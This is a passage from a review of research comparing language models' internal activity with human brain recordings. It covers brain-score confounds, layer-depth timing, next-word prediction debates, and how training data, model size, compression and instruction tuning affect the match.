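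The link between brain scores and next-word prediction has also appeared in larger datasets. Nastase cites a study by Caucheteux and King with fMRI recordings from 100 people and MEG recordings from 95, and one by Antonello and Huth in which each person listened to five hours of stories. Hadidi and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed but leaning towards a link. One study found the link within each class of model but not across classes, and Caucheteux and King found that brain scores can stop following next-word prediction as training continues.

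So the link depends on the dataset, and the larger datasets have more power to detect it. The link doesn't necessarily mean that the brain predicts words. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) suggests that learning to predict text may simply lead a model to discover features that are useful for many purposes, including predicting brain activity.

Nastase also argues that the three datasets are unusual. In two of them, participants read short passages or isolated sentences at a fixed pace, which is unlike ordinary reading and may give language models little context. The choice of brain areas could also matter, because the test used to identify the language network tends to select areas that respond strongly to all sentences, whereas an encoding model needs responses that differ between sentences. Hadidi and colleagues reply that responses in the language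 network vary reliably between sentences, but they accept that position and word rate might predict these responses unusually well.

The journal version is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributed the interesting connections in these datasets largely to "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". The published paper says that "some apparent alignment" arose this way, limits its conclusions to the three datasets, and includes a table of studies that avoided the problems. It also makes technical changes that Nastase requested, such as using only the training data to standardise the features.

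However, longer and more natural recordings don't remove the confounds. Antonello and colleagues found a positional signal in the first 100 seconds of stories and left those seconds out of their tests. Newer studies build such checks into the analysis. For example, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) compares each language model with a range of controls and counts only its advantage over the best of them. One control uses random features that change over time as smoothly as the model's own. This is a general version of the idea behind OASM.

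### A few directions carry the match

Even a sound brain score does not show how much of a language model is involved in the match. Paris and Finn measured this in an October 2026 preprint, *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*. They used recordings of people listening to a podcast, watching a film and hearing stories, with contiguous blocks or whole stories held out. Two datasets came from electrodes inside the skull and the third from fMRI. The models included GPT2-XL, the more recent Llama 3 and an untrained GPT-2.

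Their method, *reduced-rank regression*, looks for the smallest set of directions in a model's activity that predicts the brain as well as the whole model does. A direction here is a weighted sum of the model's units. The method has four steps:

1. Fit an encoding model to all the recording sites at once. If X is the language model's activity and W the fitted weights, the predicted responses are XW.
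2. Find the k patterns across recording sites that capture most of the variation in these predictions, and call them V.
3. Compute WV, which gives k weighted sums of the language model's units, and discard everything else in the model.
4. Fit a new encoding model to these k sums and test it on held-out data. Repeat with larger values of k until the score stops improving.

If the predicted responses at 100 electrodes all rise and fall together, some more strongly than others, one weighted sum of the model's units is enough to predict them all, so k is 1.

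Paris and Finn needed only 1% to 3% of the original dimensions to recover the full score. For GPT2-XL, which has 1,600 units in a layer, that would be 16 to 48 dimensions. Reduced sets often scored slightly higher than the whole layer, presumably because the discarded dimensions added noise. For the podcast recordings, about 20 dimensions were enough on average.

For comparison, they also chose directions by principal component analysis, which picks those along which the language model's activity varies most, without using the brain data. They usually needed hundreds of these directions to reach the same score. The largest differences between words inside the model are therefore not the ones that best predict brain activity. This is one reason RSA and an encoding model can give different results for the same network.

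The directions generalized across participants. When Paris and Finn chose them using all but one of the participants and then fitted new weights for the person left out, they still needed only tens of dimensions. Directions chosen on one dataset also worked on another, though less efficiently. Part of that loss seems to come from differences between the datasets' texts, since directions chosen without any brain data transferred badly between the same pairs of datasets.

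In all three datasets, sentence position and the uncertainty of GPT-2's next-word predictions were easier to decode from the directions than from the same number of principal components. In some cases, so was the loudness of the speech. The models had received only a transcript, so the directions must include features of the words that vary with loudness, not loudness itself. Position and other correlates of speech may therefore contribute to the match in natural listening too, but this analysis does not show how much of the score depends on them.

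So few directions may be enough because the recordings contain only a few dozen distinguishable signals. In that case no model could use more, and better recordings might reveal a broader match. Another possibility is that the brain activity contains much more that the language models do not represent. Paris and Finn's analysis cannot show which explanation is correct. Either way, a high score on current recordings is evidence about only a small part of what the model represents.

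## Model layers and the timing of brain responses to speech

Two studies from late 2025 tested whether language models and the brain form their representations in the same order, which a brain score doesn't show. Both compared the models' layers with the timing of people's brain responses to speech, and found that shallow layers match earlier responses best and deep layers match later ones.

### Layer depth and response time

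Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded from nine epilepsy patients who already had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers ran the transcript through GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and Llama 2, which has 32. They then calculated how closely the depth of a layer tracks the timing of the response it predicts best:

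1. Take one layer's activity for each word, reduced to 50 dimensions, and fit an encoding model that predicts the activity at an electrode at one *lag*, which is the time before or after the word begins.
2. Repeat this for every lag from 2 seconds before the word to 2 seconds after it, in steps of 25 milliseconds. Average the scores over all the electrodes in a brain area.
3. Find the lag at which the layer's score peaks.
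4. Do the same for the other layers, and correlate the 48 peak lags with the layer numbers.

For GPT2-XL and the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, the correlation was 0.85. The number describes the order of the peaks and is unrelated to their height, as some invented values show:

| Layer | Best score | Lag of best score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 50 ms |
| 25 | 0.16 | 150 ms |
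| 45 | 0.12 | 250 ms |

In this example, the correlation between layer and lag is 1, although the middle layer predicts best. The correlation would still be 1 if every score were ten times lower, or if the peaks came at 150, 151 and 152 milliseconds. In the real data, prediction was also strongest near the middle, at layer 22.

The main results cover the 1,709 words that GPT2-XL guessed correctly from the preceding text. The researchers also analysed 1,808 words that were not among its five best guesses:

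| Area | Electrodes | Correlation, guessed words | Correlation, missed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | No clear order | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The first area is close to the auditory cortex and probably responds more to the sounds of speech than to whole words. The peaks were most spread out in the temporal pole, where layer 1 peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after.

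The p-values for these correlations are extremely small, but they were calculated as if the 48 layers were independent. Each layer only adds an update to the one before, so neighbouring layers are very similar and will tend to peak at similar times. More reassuringly, deeper layers still peaked later in a separate analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and between patients.

### Twenty-two models and ten hours of audiobooks

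Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, tested whether this order appears in other models and what it depends on. They compared 22 models with MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. Their regression predicted the model's activity from the brain's, rather than the reverse. For nine layers of each model, they found the period when the regression's score was within 5% of its maximum and took the middle of that period as the layer's peak time. The *temporal score* is the correlation between these nine peak times and the layers' depths.

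Averaged over nine recent and older models, the peak times gave a temporal score of 0.99. Averaging removes much of the noise, so single models can score lower, and GPT2-XL had the lowest score of the nine, at 0.85. Other comparisons showed what raises or lowers the score:

| What varied | Temporal score |
|---|---|
| Size, in a family of models trained on the same data | 0.44 with 14 million weights, 0.96 with 12 billion |
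| Length of the text given to Llama 3.2 | 0.19 with one word, 0.93 with 1,000 words |
| Predictability of the words | 0.83 for the most surprising quarter, 0.92 for the most expected |
| Direction of context | Not significant for BERT and RoBERTa, which also use later words |
| Training | No order in untrained models |

The gains from model size and context length shrank as each increased. Most of the benefit of context came from the first 50 words, and models with about 70 billion weights did no better than much smaller ones. The order of layers also matched the timing of brain responses in Mamba and RecurrentGemma, which carry a running state forward as recurrent networks do, so the match doesn't depend on the transformer design.

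With only nine layers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the low scores in the table are imprecise. Also, if a layer barely predicts the brain's responses, its curve is nearly flat and noise determines where the peak falls. Part of the apparent effect of size and training may therefore come from how strongly each model matches the brain, even though the temporal score is meant to be independent of that. This doesn't explain the result for BERT and RoBERTa, which matched the brain about as strongly as the other models did.

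### What a shared order can show

A transformer computes its layers in order, but the time each layer takes depends on the hardware, and nothing in the model corresponds to the 100 milliseconds between two brain responses. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a single brain area seems to do over time what the model does across its layers. They suggest that recurrent networks stacked in layers might be a better model of the brain. The temporal score shows only that two sequences run in the same direction, whereas DSA estimates the rule by which activity changes over time.

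Early brain responses should match the first stages of any system that starts with single words and gradually adds context, and late responses should match its last stages. A listener who hears "bank" has to recognise the word before using the sentence to work out whether it means a riverbank, and a model has to start from the word too. A similar order appears in vision, where the shallow layers of image networks match earlier responses.

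Goldstein and colleagues tested a more traditional sequence of features for speech sounds, parts of words, grammar and meaning. It predicted brain activity less well than the language models did, and its levels showed no significant order in time. But the sequence has only four levels, so a correlation across them must exceed 0.95 to be significant. The researchers acknowledge that other versions of the traditional features might do better.

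The order in which the layers peak could also come from the order of the words. Suppose the podcast contains "the cat sat on the mat". To represent "mat", Goldstein and colleagues used the model's activity after it had read "the cat sat on the", so that the model, like the listener, had not yet received the word. At that point the early layers mostly represent "the", which the listener has already heard, and the late layers represent what is likely to come next. The brain responds to "the" before it responds to "mat", so early layers would match earlier brain activity even if the brain did nothing resembling the model's intermediate steps. In the temporal pole, layer 1's match with brain activity peaked before the word began, which fits this explanation.

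The researchers tested a simple version of this idea by replacing the 46 middle layers with mixtures of the first and last layers in varying proportions, and repeated this 10,000 times. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order than the mixtures. Early and late layers also predicted brain activity in the inferior frontal gyrus in the same order after the researchers removed what those layers shared with the best layer. These controls rule out a steady blend of two words, but the real layers could still move from one word to the next less regularly.

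Some of the MEG results fit the same explanation. A model with one word of context, or with very few weights, is bad at predicting the next word, so its late layers would contain less information about that word. BERT and RoBERTa were not trained to continue a text, so their late layers should shift less towards the next word. But the order in the inferior frontal gyrus was nearly as strong for words that GPT2-XL failed to predict, which is hard to explain if the late layers match the brain only by predicting the right word. Removing the neighbouring words' own vectors from every layer and locating the peaks again would help separate the two explanations.

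### Whether the brain predicts the next word

Many neuroscientists think that the brain, like a language model, constantly predicts the next word. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for such predictions in people listening to the same podcast. They first asked 50 other people to read the transcript and guess each word from the ten before it. The guesses were right 28% of the time, and the words that people guessed easily tended to be those to which GPT-2 gave a high probability (a correlation of 0.79).

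Those readers were told to guess, so the researchers then looked at the nine patients, who were only listening. Each word's static vector predicted the patients' brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 guessed wrongly, activity before the word fitted the vector of the guessed word, and activity afterwards fitted that of the spoken word. The researchers concluded that brains and language models are both "engaged in continuous next-word prediction before word onset".

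Two reanalyses published in April 2026, which share an author, question this conclusion. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to the sound of the recording, which cannot predict anything. In a Sherlock Holmes story, the sound just before "Holmes" is often "Sherlock", so a regression can use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the sound before it. Vectors for upcoming words predicted earlier sound, and did so better when the upcoming word was easy to guess. Both effects had been treated as signs of prediction in the brain, and both also appeared in the sound of the original podcast.

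The 2022 study had tried the usual corrections, deleting repeated word pairs and removing the previous word's vector from the current one, but these did not remove the problem. Schönmann and colleagues found that after a more thorough version of the second correction, a word's vector no longer predicted the previous word's vector but still predicted the previous word's sound. The corrected vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word, so the regression can relearn that "Sherlock" usually comes before it. The same would happen with brain activity that only reflects the word just heard. The result for wrong guesses may have a similar cause, because GPT-2 derives its guess from the preceding words, so the guess is probably related to them.

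This shows that brain activity before a word can look predictive even when the brain isn't predicting, but it doesn't rule out prediction. Schönmann and colleagues accept that the brain does predict, citing evidence that reading times and brain responses depend on how predictable a word is. They suggest that future studies test whether upcoming words predict brain activity better than they predict the stimulus, which was not the case in their MEG data.

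The other reanalysis, *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2026), tested whether brain activity before a word resembles the activity the word later produces. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues used the podcast and audiobook recordings from the 22-model study and kept the training and test data apart in time. A word's vector again predicted activity from before the word began, even after they removed the influence of the eight previous words and deleted repeated word pairs.

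They then took the encoding model fitted to activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began and tested it on activity from other times. If the brain activates its representation of "Holmes" in advance, the same weights should work before and after the word. Before the word, the weights worked only in a narrow window close to its start, which could account for at most 400 milliseconds of the effect. When the researchers removed the part of the earlier activity that they could predict from the later activity, this overlap between the two periods disappeared, but the word's vector still predicted the earlier activity. Most of the effect therefore did not come from an early copy of the response to the word.

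*Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) reported that the brain predicts several words ahead. In fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories, adding the vectors of future words to an encoding model improved its predictions of the current brain response. Azizpour and colleagues also tested this in the MEG and ECoG recordings. They found that adding a future word helped only once the listener had heard it, whereas adding past words helped throughout. They suggest that fMRI is too slow to separate individual words, so the earlier result may reflect the general meaning of a passage.

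The journal's editors called these findings valuable but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer objected that the brain might represent an expected word in a more abstract form than a heard one, in which case the two patterns need not match. Azizpour and colleagues agreed to narrow their claim, but replied that adding future words should have helped if the brain represented them in any form that a linear model can capture. That reply is reasonable, especially since they found the same result with static vectors, which contain no predictions. Another reviewer noted that the study left out words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens (these tend to be longer and rarer), gave the model only 50 tokens of context, and reported few significance tests. The researchers have promised to address all three points.

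Models trained on prediction may also match the brain simply because the training leads them to generally useful features. For example, a model has to represent "keys" as plural to continue "the keys to the cabinet", and a listener needs the same information to understand the sentence. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* reports that the representations within a language model that best predict future words are worse than others at predicting brain activity. This fits the 2025 studies, in which the middle layers matched the brain better than the last layers, which are closest to the model's prediction.

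In the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026), one of the researchers who proposed that explanation, adds that encoding results are correlations and calls for experiments that test causes. The brain very probably anticipates some words, but activity before a word begins is weak evidence of this. Anticipating words while listening is also different from having learned a language by predicting them, and all of these recordings come from people who already knew the language.

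### Measures of brain dynamics applied to text generation

The studies of layers treat depth as if it were time. Another approach follows a model's activity from one generated token to the next. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) used two measures that neuroscientists use to distinguish waking from anaesthesia to analyse GPT-2-medium as it generated 256 tokens. They recorded 128 units at each token and treated each unit's activity as a signal over time.

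The *Hurst exponent*, H, describes how long fluctuations persist. The researchers compute a running total of a signal's deviations from its average, divide it into windows of s tokens, and measure how far it deviates from a straight line in each window. The typical distance from the line grows in proportion to s^H. Making the windows four times longer doubles this distance when H is 0.5, as for a signal with no memory, and multiplies it by about 2.6 when H is 0.7. Waking brain activity typically has an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8.

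*Metastability* describes how much the coordination between signals varies over time. It is the standard deviation of R, a number that measures how closely the signals' cycles line up at each moment, from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (perfect alignment). If R is 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, metastability is 0.3. If R stays at 0.8, metastability is zero.

Ugail and Howard combined the two measures into one index. The index was higher when the model answered prompts that called for reasoning than when it repeated a phrase, chose its words very randomly, or ran with damaged layers. They did not compare the model with brain recordings, and they state that the index doesn't imply subjective experience.

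The index would also be hard to use for such a comparison. It is highest when the Hurst exponent is 0.7, a value chosen to match waking brains, so some of the resemblance is built in. The researchers also rescaled each measure to average zero over their own 75 trials, so a score has no meaning outside that set. The cycles they analysed last about 7 to 20 tokens, and a faster computer would produce those tokens in less time without changing the index, whereas a brain rhythm is defined partly by its timing. Even a matching exponent would be little evidence about mechanism, since Harold Hurst, the hydrologist the measure is named after, found persistent fluctuations in the flow of the Nile.

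The index may also depend more on the text than on how the model produces it. Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, which come earlier in the computation, so the damage could affect the recorded layers only by changing the words the model generated and then read back. Repetitive, random and well-reasoned texts differ in how their words vary over time, so activity that only followed the words would differ too. Researchers could test this by computing the index from static vectors of the generated words, much as the podcast's sound was used to test the evidence for prediction.

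## What training on human text contributes

A trained language model's brain score can reflect both its architecture and what it learned from text, so the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Researchers can separate the two by comparing models that share an architecture but learned from different data, or by testing one model repeatedly during training.

### Protein sequences instead of text

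A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Some transformers learn to fill in missing letters in these strings, much as BERT learns to fill in missing words. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used three of these models as controls because they resemble BERT in design and training task but have never processed human language.

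The recordings came from the smaller Pereira2018 experiment, in which six people read 243 sentences in an fMRI scanner. (The paper refers to 19 text models, but its appendix lists 16, plus the three protein models.) The best unidirectional text model, OPT-2.7B, had a brain score of 0.65, and the best bidirectional ones scored 0.46. The protein models averaged 0.03 or less, compared with 0.23 for the weakest text model. Parra concludes that the match is specific to models trained on human language.

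Parra divided the sentences into five parts and tested on each in turn, but doesn't mention keeping sentences from the same passage together. If the division was random, the leak between neighbouring sentences inflated the scores. Feghhi and colleagues found a large leak in this same experiment. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues found that holding out whole topics halved trained models' raw scores on the Pereira2018 recordings. The figure of 0.65 is therefore probably too high.

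Comparing text models with protein models doesn't control for this leak. Text models benefit from it because neighbouring sentences share words and a topic. A protein model's vocabulary is little more than the letters for the amino acids, so the model probably doesn't capture what the sentences have in common. The leak could therefore widen the gap between text models and protein models.

The protein models' near-zero scores are also lower than a lack of training on human text alone would explain. An untrained language model has learned nothing from human text either, yet AlKhamissi and colleagues found that it scored about half as high as a trained one, even with whole topics held out. The protein models may have been unable to take in English sentences in a usable form.

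Parra also set the text models' position signals to zero, which lowered some scores by up to 0.4. The drop could mean that word order matters to the match. But zeroing the signals could also remove information about sentence length, a known confound in these recordings, and it gives a model input unlike any it was trained on.

### The same design with a different main language

A fairer control is a model that can process the sentences but learned mostly from another language. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*, 49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. The researchers held out one of nine recording sessions at a time, which kept most neighbouring sentences together.

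The study tested seven models: GPT-2 Medium, LLaMA-2, Baichuan2, mBERT, XLM-R, BLOOM and Qwen2.5. The most informative comparison is between LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2, which have nearly the same design and 7 billion weights each. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text is English, while about 55% of Baichuan2's is Chinese. The table gives brain scores for these two models and for XLM-R, which was trained on text in many languages.

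| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The recordings for each language came from a different institution, so differences between the columns may partly reflect the scanners. But scanner differences can't explain why LLaMA-2 does better on the English recordings and Baichuan2 on the Chinese ones, since both models were tested on the same data.

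LLaMA-2's trouble with Chinese may come partly from how it splits words into tokens. It uses 3.8 tokens per Chinese word on average, compared with 1.6 for Baichuan2. Tokenization doesn't explain Baichuan2's lower score for English, because the two models split English words almost identically.

The reversal shows that English has no inherent advantage, but not whether the match depends on how much text a model has learned from in a language or on how similar that language is to the model's main one. Guo and colleagues measured the distance between two languages as the share of grammatical features on which they differ, which is 0.21 for English and French, 0.44 for French and Chinese, and 0.48 for English and Chinese. Baichuan2 scored higher for English than for French, although French is closer to Chinese by this measure. If Baichuan2 learned from more English than French, this would fit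 an effect of the amount of training text, but the difference in scores is small.

The researchers also used a regression to estimate each effect while holding the other constant. They report that both matter and that the amount of training text explains more. But three languages give only three distances, which leaves about one degree of freedom, and Guo and colleagues say that at least ten languages are needed to confirm the effect of distance. The estimate for training text is also puzzling, because a partial correlation of −0.47 with the brain score, taken literally, means that more text in a language goes with a worse match. The direct comparison of LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 is much better evidence.

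A single model, XLM-R, matched all three groups about equally well. Part of that match is shared across the languages. When Guo and colleagues fitted an encoding model to English listeners, it predicted the recordings of French and Chinese listeners with correlations of 0.151 and 0.109. Models fitted to listeners of the same language reached 0.197 and 0.191. The shared part probably includes meaning, but everyone heard the same story, so anything else that changes as the plot advances could also carry over.

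### Which skills the match follows

Guo and colleagues also found that models had lower brain scores in languages whose text they predicted badly (a correlation of −0.62 between prediction error and score). The match may therefore depend on how well a model has learned the language. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried to find out which language skills matter, using a distinction between two kinds of competence:

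- *Formal competence* is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as knowing that "the author whom the critics praised was late" is correct and "were late" is not.
- *Functional competence* is the ability to use language to deal with the world, which takes factual knowledge, reasoning and an understanding of other people. An example is knowing that a glass dropped on a stone floor will probably break.

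Patients with damage confined to the brain's language areas can lose much of their language and still reason and do arithmetic.

AlKhamissi and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order, in eight sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They tested each size at 34 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training, from the untrained network to about 300 billion tokens. For each copy they measured three things:

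1. *Brain score.* They selected 128 units that responded more to sentences than to lists of non-words, the same contrast that identifies the language network in people. An encoding model then used these units to predict recordings from five datasets, with whole topics or stories held out where possible.
2. *Formal competence.* Two sets of tests checked whether the model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones.
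3. *Functional competence.* Six sets of tests covered science questions, common sense, and physical and social reasoning. Only the five larger models took part in this comparison, because the smallest ones did no better than chance on many of the tests.

The brain score barely changed over the first 128 million tokens. It then rose sharply and levelled off after 2 to 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the training text. Formal competence levelled off at about the same time, after roughly 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept improving. The brain score followed formal competence significantly more closely. Four billion tokens is still more than 50 times what a child might hear in ten years.

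The plateau also appeared in a newer model, SmolLM2-360M, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its average brain score stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 from 250 billion tokens onward. At the last checkpoint, its score was 1.05 on Pereira2018 but only 0.05 on a collection of spoken stories. A score above 1 should be impossible, so the noise ceiling for Pereira2018 is probably too low.

AlKhamissi and colleagues say that formal competence drives the match, but their evidence is only that the two rise and flatten together. Anything else a model learns early would produce the same pattern. Word meanings are an obvious candidate, since they accounted for much of GPT2-XL's score on Pereira2018. The way the units were selected may also favour formal competence, because units that distinguish sentences from non-words needn't be the ones that store facts or support reasoning. The ranking of the models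 stayed much the same with 4,096 units instead of 128, so the number of units is less of a concern, but the way they were chosen is still a concern.

### Why better models may become less similar

The brain's language network may mainly handle the form of language, while people rely largely on other brain areas for facts and reasoning. If so, a model that goes on to learn facts and reasoning would perform better without matching the language network more closely. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't test whether these later gains improve the match with those other areas.

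A model can also become better than people at predicting words. If a story quotes a line from an obscure poem, a model that has seen the poem many times expects every word, while a reader who doesn't know it slows down at the unusual ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models' prediction errors with the reading times of 180 people. The two became more similar early in training, then less similar as the models improved. After about 2 billion training tokens, better next-word prediction no longer went with a higher brain score.

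The paper's subtitle says that language models "outgrow" the human language network. The reading times support this better than the brain recordings do. As models became more capable, their word predictions clearly became less human-like, but their match with the brain recordings mostly stayed level.

### Model size and compression

Larger models often have higher brain scores. To remove the advantage of having more units, AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from every model. The average score was then lower for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights than for the one with 1 billion.

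*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) found a plateau instead. The study tested Qwen2.5, LLaMA 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 models with 1 to 14 billion weights on fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion weights did as well as those with 7 to 14 billion, and models with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion-weight model scored about 0.92, and the smallest model scored 0.07 lower. The models received at most 20 words of earlier context, so the study could not detect any advantage that larger models get from longer passages.

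Oota and colleagues also compressed the models, either by storing each weight less precisely or by setting the smallest weights to zero. Most methods barely changed the brain score. The 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model still scored 0.91 with half its weights removed. But simple classifiers trained on the compressed models' activity did worse at identifying features of grammar, word structure and the links between sentences. The smallest models, by contrast, did well on these language tests but had lower brain scores.

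These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models match brains because of their formal competence. Paris and Finn found that a few dozen directions account for the whole score. Compression may therefore damage a model's handling of grammar while leaving those directions nearly intact.

Other studies still find a benefit from size. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, report that similarity to brain activity rose from the 7-billion-weight to the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, found that larger models better matched both fMRI recordings and eye movements from people reading. But in the study *Eyettention II*, the smallest transformers tested gave the best predictions of eye movements. Size probably helps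 up to a few billion weights. Beyond that, the effect of size seems to depend on the measure, the number of units and the length of the context.

### Instruction tuning and specialised training

All these models start with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict text. Developers then use *post-training* to make a model follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Instruction tuning, a common first stage, trains the model on examples of requests paired with good responses.

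The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed:

- *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) tested 25 models and found that it raised the match with brain activity by about 6%, which would take a score of 0.50 to 0.53. It didn't make the models better at matching people's reading behaviour.
- *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 open models and also found a better match after instruction tuning. Ren and colleagues report a similar benefit from post-training.
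- Gao and colleagues found no benefit comparable to that of size, a contrast that Nastase (2025), in *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, highlights in a commentary.

One reason for Gao and colleagues' result may be that tuning made the models worse at predicting the test sentences. According to the supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, the average prediction error was 4.88 for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and higher for two models made by tuning it, at 5.38 for Alpaca and 5.26 for Vicuna.

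An average over the whole brain could also hide changes that differ between regions. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B into "experts" in six areas: sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content, and reasoning. They made each expert either by fine-tuning a model on suitable text or by adding an instruction to its input. They then tested whether the social expert, for instance, best predicted activity in the brain regions that earlier studies had linked to social thinking.

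For each region, the researchers ranked the six experts by how much better they predicted that region than the rest of the brain. By chance, the matching expert would rank 3.5 on average. With LLaMA-3 and instructions alone, its average rank was 1.94 in three people listening to stories. The matching experts ranked better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the difference was significant in 12. Overall accuracy hardly changed. In the largest dataset, turning LLaMA-3 into experts raised it by 0.1% with instructions and 1.0% with fine-tuning, and neither change was significant.

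Control models suggest that the content of the specialisation matters. Training on text in pirate English and other odd styles changed the models' predictions nearly four times as much, but not in the regions expected from the six areas. For Qwen3, however, a list of words from each area worked as well as the full instruction on two of the three datasets, so vocabulary may explain some of the effect. The effect is also tiny. In every test, the matching expert's correlation with brain activity in its own region was less than 0.007 above the average for the other experts.

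An instruction doesn't change a model's weights, so the features it brings out must already have been in the model. Training on text therefore seems to give a model some information relevant to brain areas outside the language network. These results don't show that the model uses this information the way those areas do.

### What carries over to the systems of 2026

Most of these studies used small open models, many of them several years old. The newest text models in Parra's study date from 2022, while Pythia, LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 were released in 2023. The studies of compression and of expert models used releases from 2024 and 2025, but none of these had more than 14 billion weights. The largest model in any of the studies is the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3 with 70 billion weights, which had the highest score in Ren and colleagues' study. Calculating a brain score requires access to a model's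 internal activity, which the developers of the leading commercial systems don't release.

The findings about pretraining probably carry over best to the leading systems, since these also begin by learning to predict text. Given the early plateau, there is little reason to expect their extra text and size to make them much more like the language network. The effect of their post-training is much less clear. It includes long reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions in mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Results from instruction tuning on a set of examples are a poor guide to its effects. The DeepSeek-R1 family was developed with reinforcement learning for reasoning, but Oota and colleagues describe the versions they used as base models and didn't compare them before and after such training. Post-training could leave the match with the brain unchanged,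 shift it between regions or reduce it.

The comparison of LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 shows that training on text in the listener's language is necessary for a large part of the match. However, once a model has learned the language, training it on more text may not improve the match, and a model that matches well may still differ from people in its grammar or reading behaviour. It is also unclear whether the text has to be written by people. Every text model in these studies was trained on human writing, so the studies can't separate the effect of learning a language from the effect of learning what people choose to say in it. Researchers could test this by training one model on human writing and another on artificial text with the same vocabulary and grammar but without human knowledge or concerns. If both matched the language network equally well, a high brain score would be evidence that a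 model had learned the language, but not that it had learned anything else from the people who wrote the text.

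## Experiments that change the sentences or the model

Language models that have processed only written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which responds to the sounds of speech. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) attributes this to word length, because words with more letters usually have more speech sounds. The models' activity reflects the number of letters and the auditory cortex responds to the sounds, so one predicts the other even though they represent different things.

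Many properties of natural text are correlated, such as the number of letters and the number of sounds in a word. If their correlation is 0.9, a model that represents only the number of letters can reach 90% of the score of a model that represents the number of sounds, and testing on more text of the same kind won't lower its score. Researchers can separate the two properties by changing the text, for example by using more words like "through" (seven letters, three sounds) and "taxi" (four letters, five sounds). They can also change the model. When Toneva's group disrupted a language model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

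### Scrambled words and changed meanings

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, tested whether the match between models and the brain's language network depends more on word meanings or on word order. They fitted an encoding model to predict the Pereira2018 brain recordings from GPT2-XL's activity on the original sentences. They then gave GPT2-XL altered versions of the test sentences and checked how well the encoding model predicted the responses of people who had read the originals. One original sentence was "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen".

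| What GPT2-XL received | Correlation with brain responses |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| The sentence with two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| The sentence in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) | 0.28 |
| Only the function words, such as "in" and "that" | 0.06 |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
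| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| A random sentence from the whole set | 0.01 |

Reversing the word order lowered the score by about a quarter, while removing the content words lowered it by more than four fifths. The pattern was similar when the researchers also fitted the encoding model to altered sentences, so the drops don't come only from giving the model unfamiliar input.

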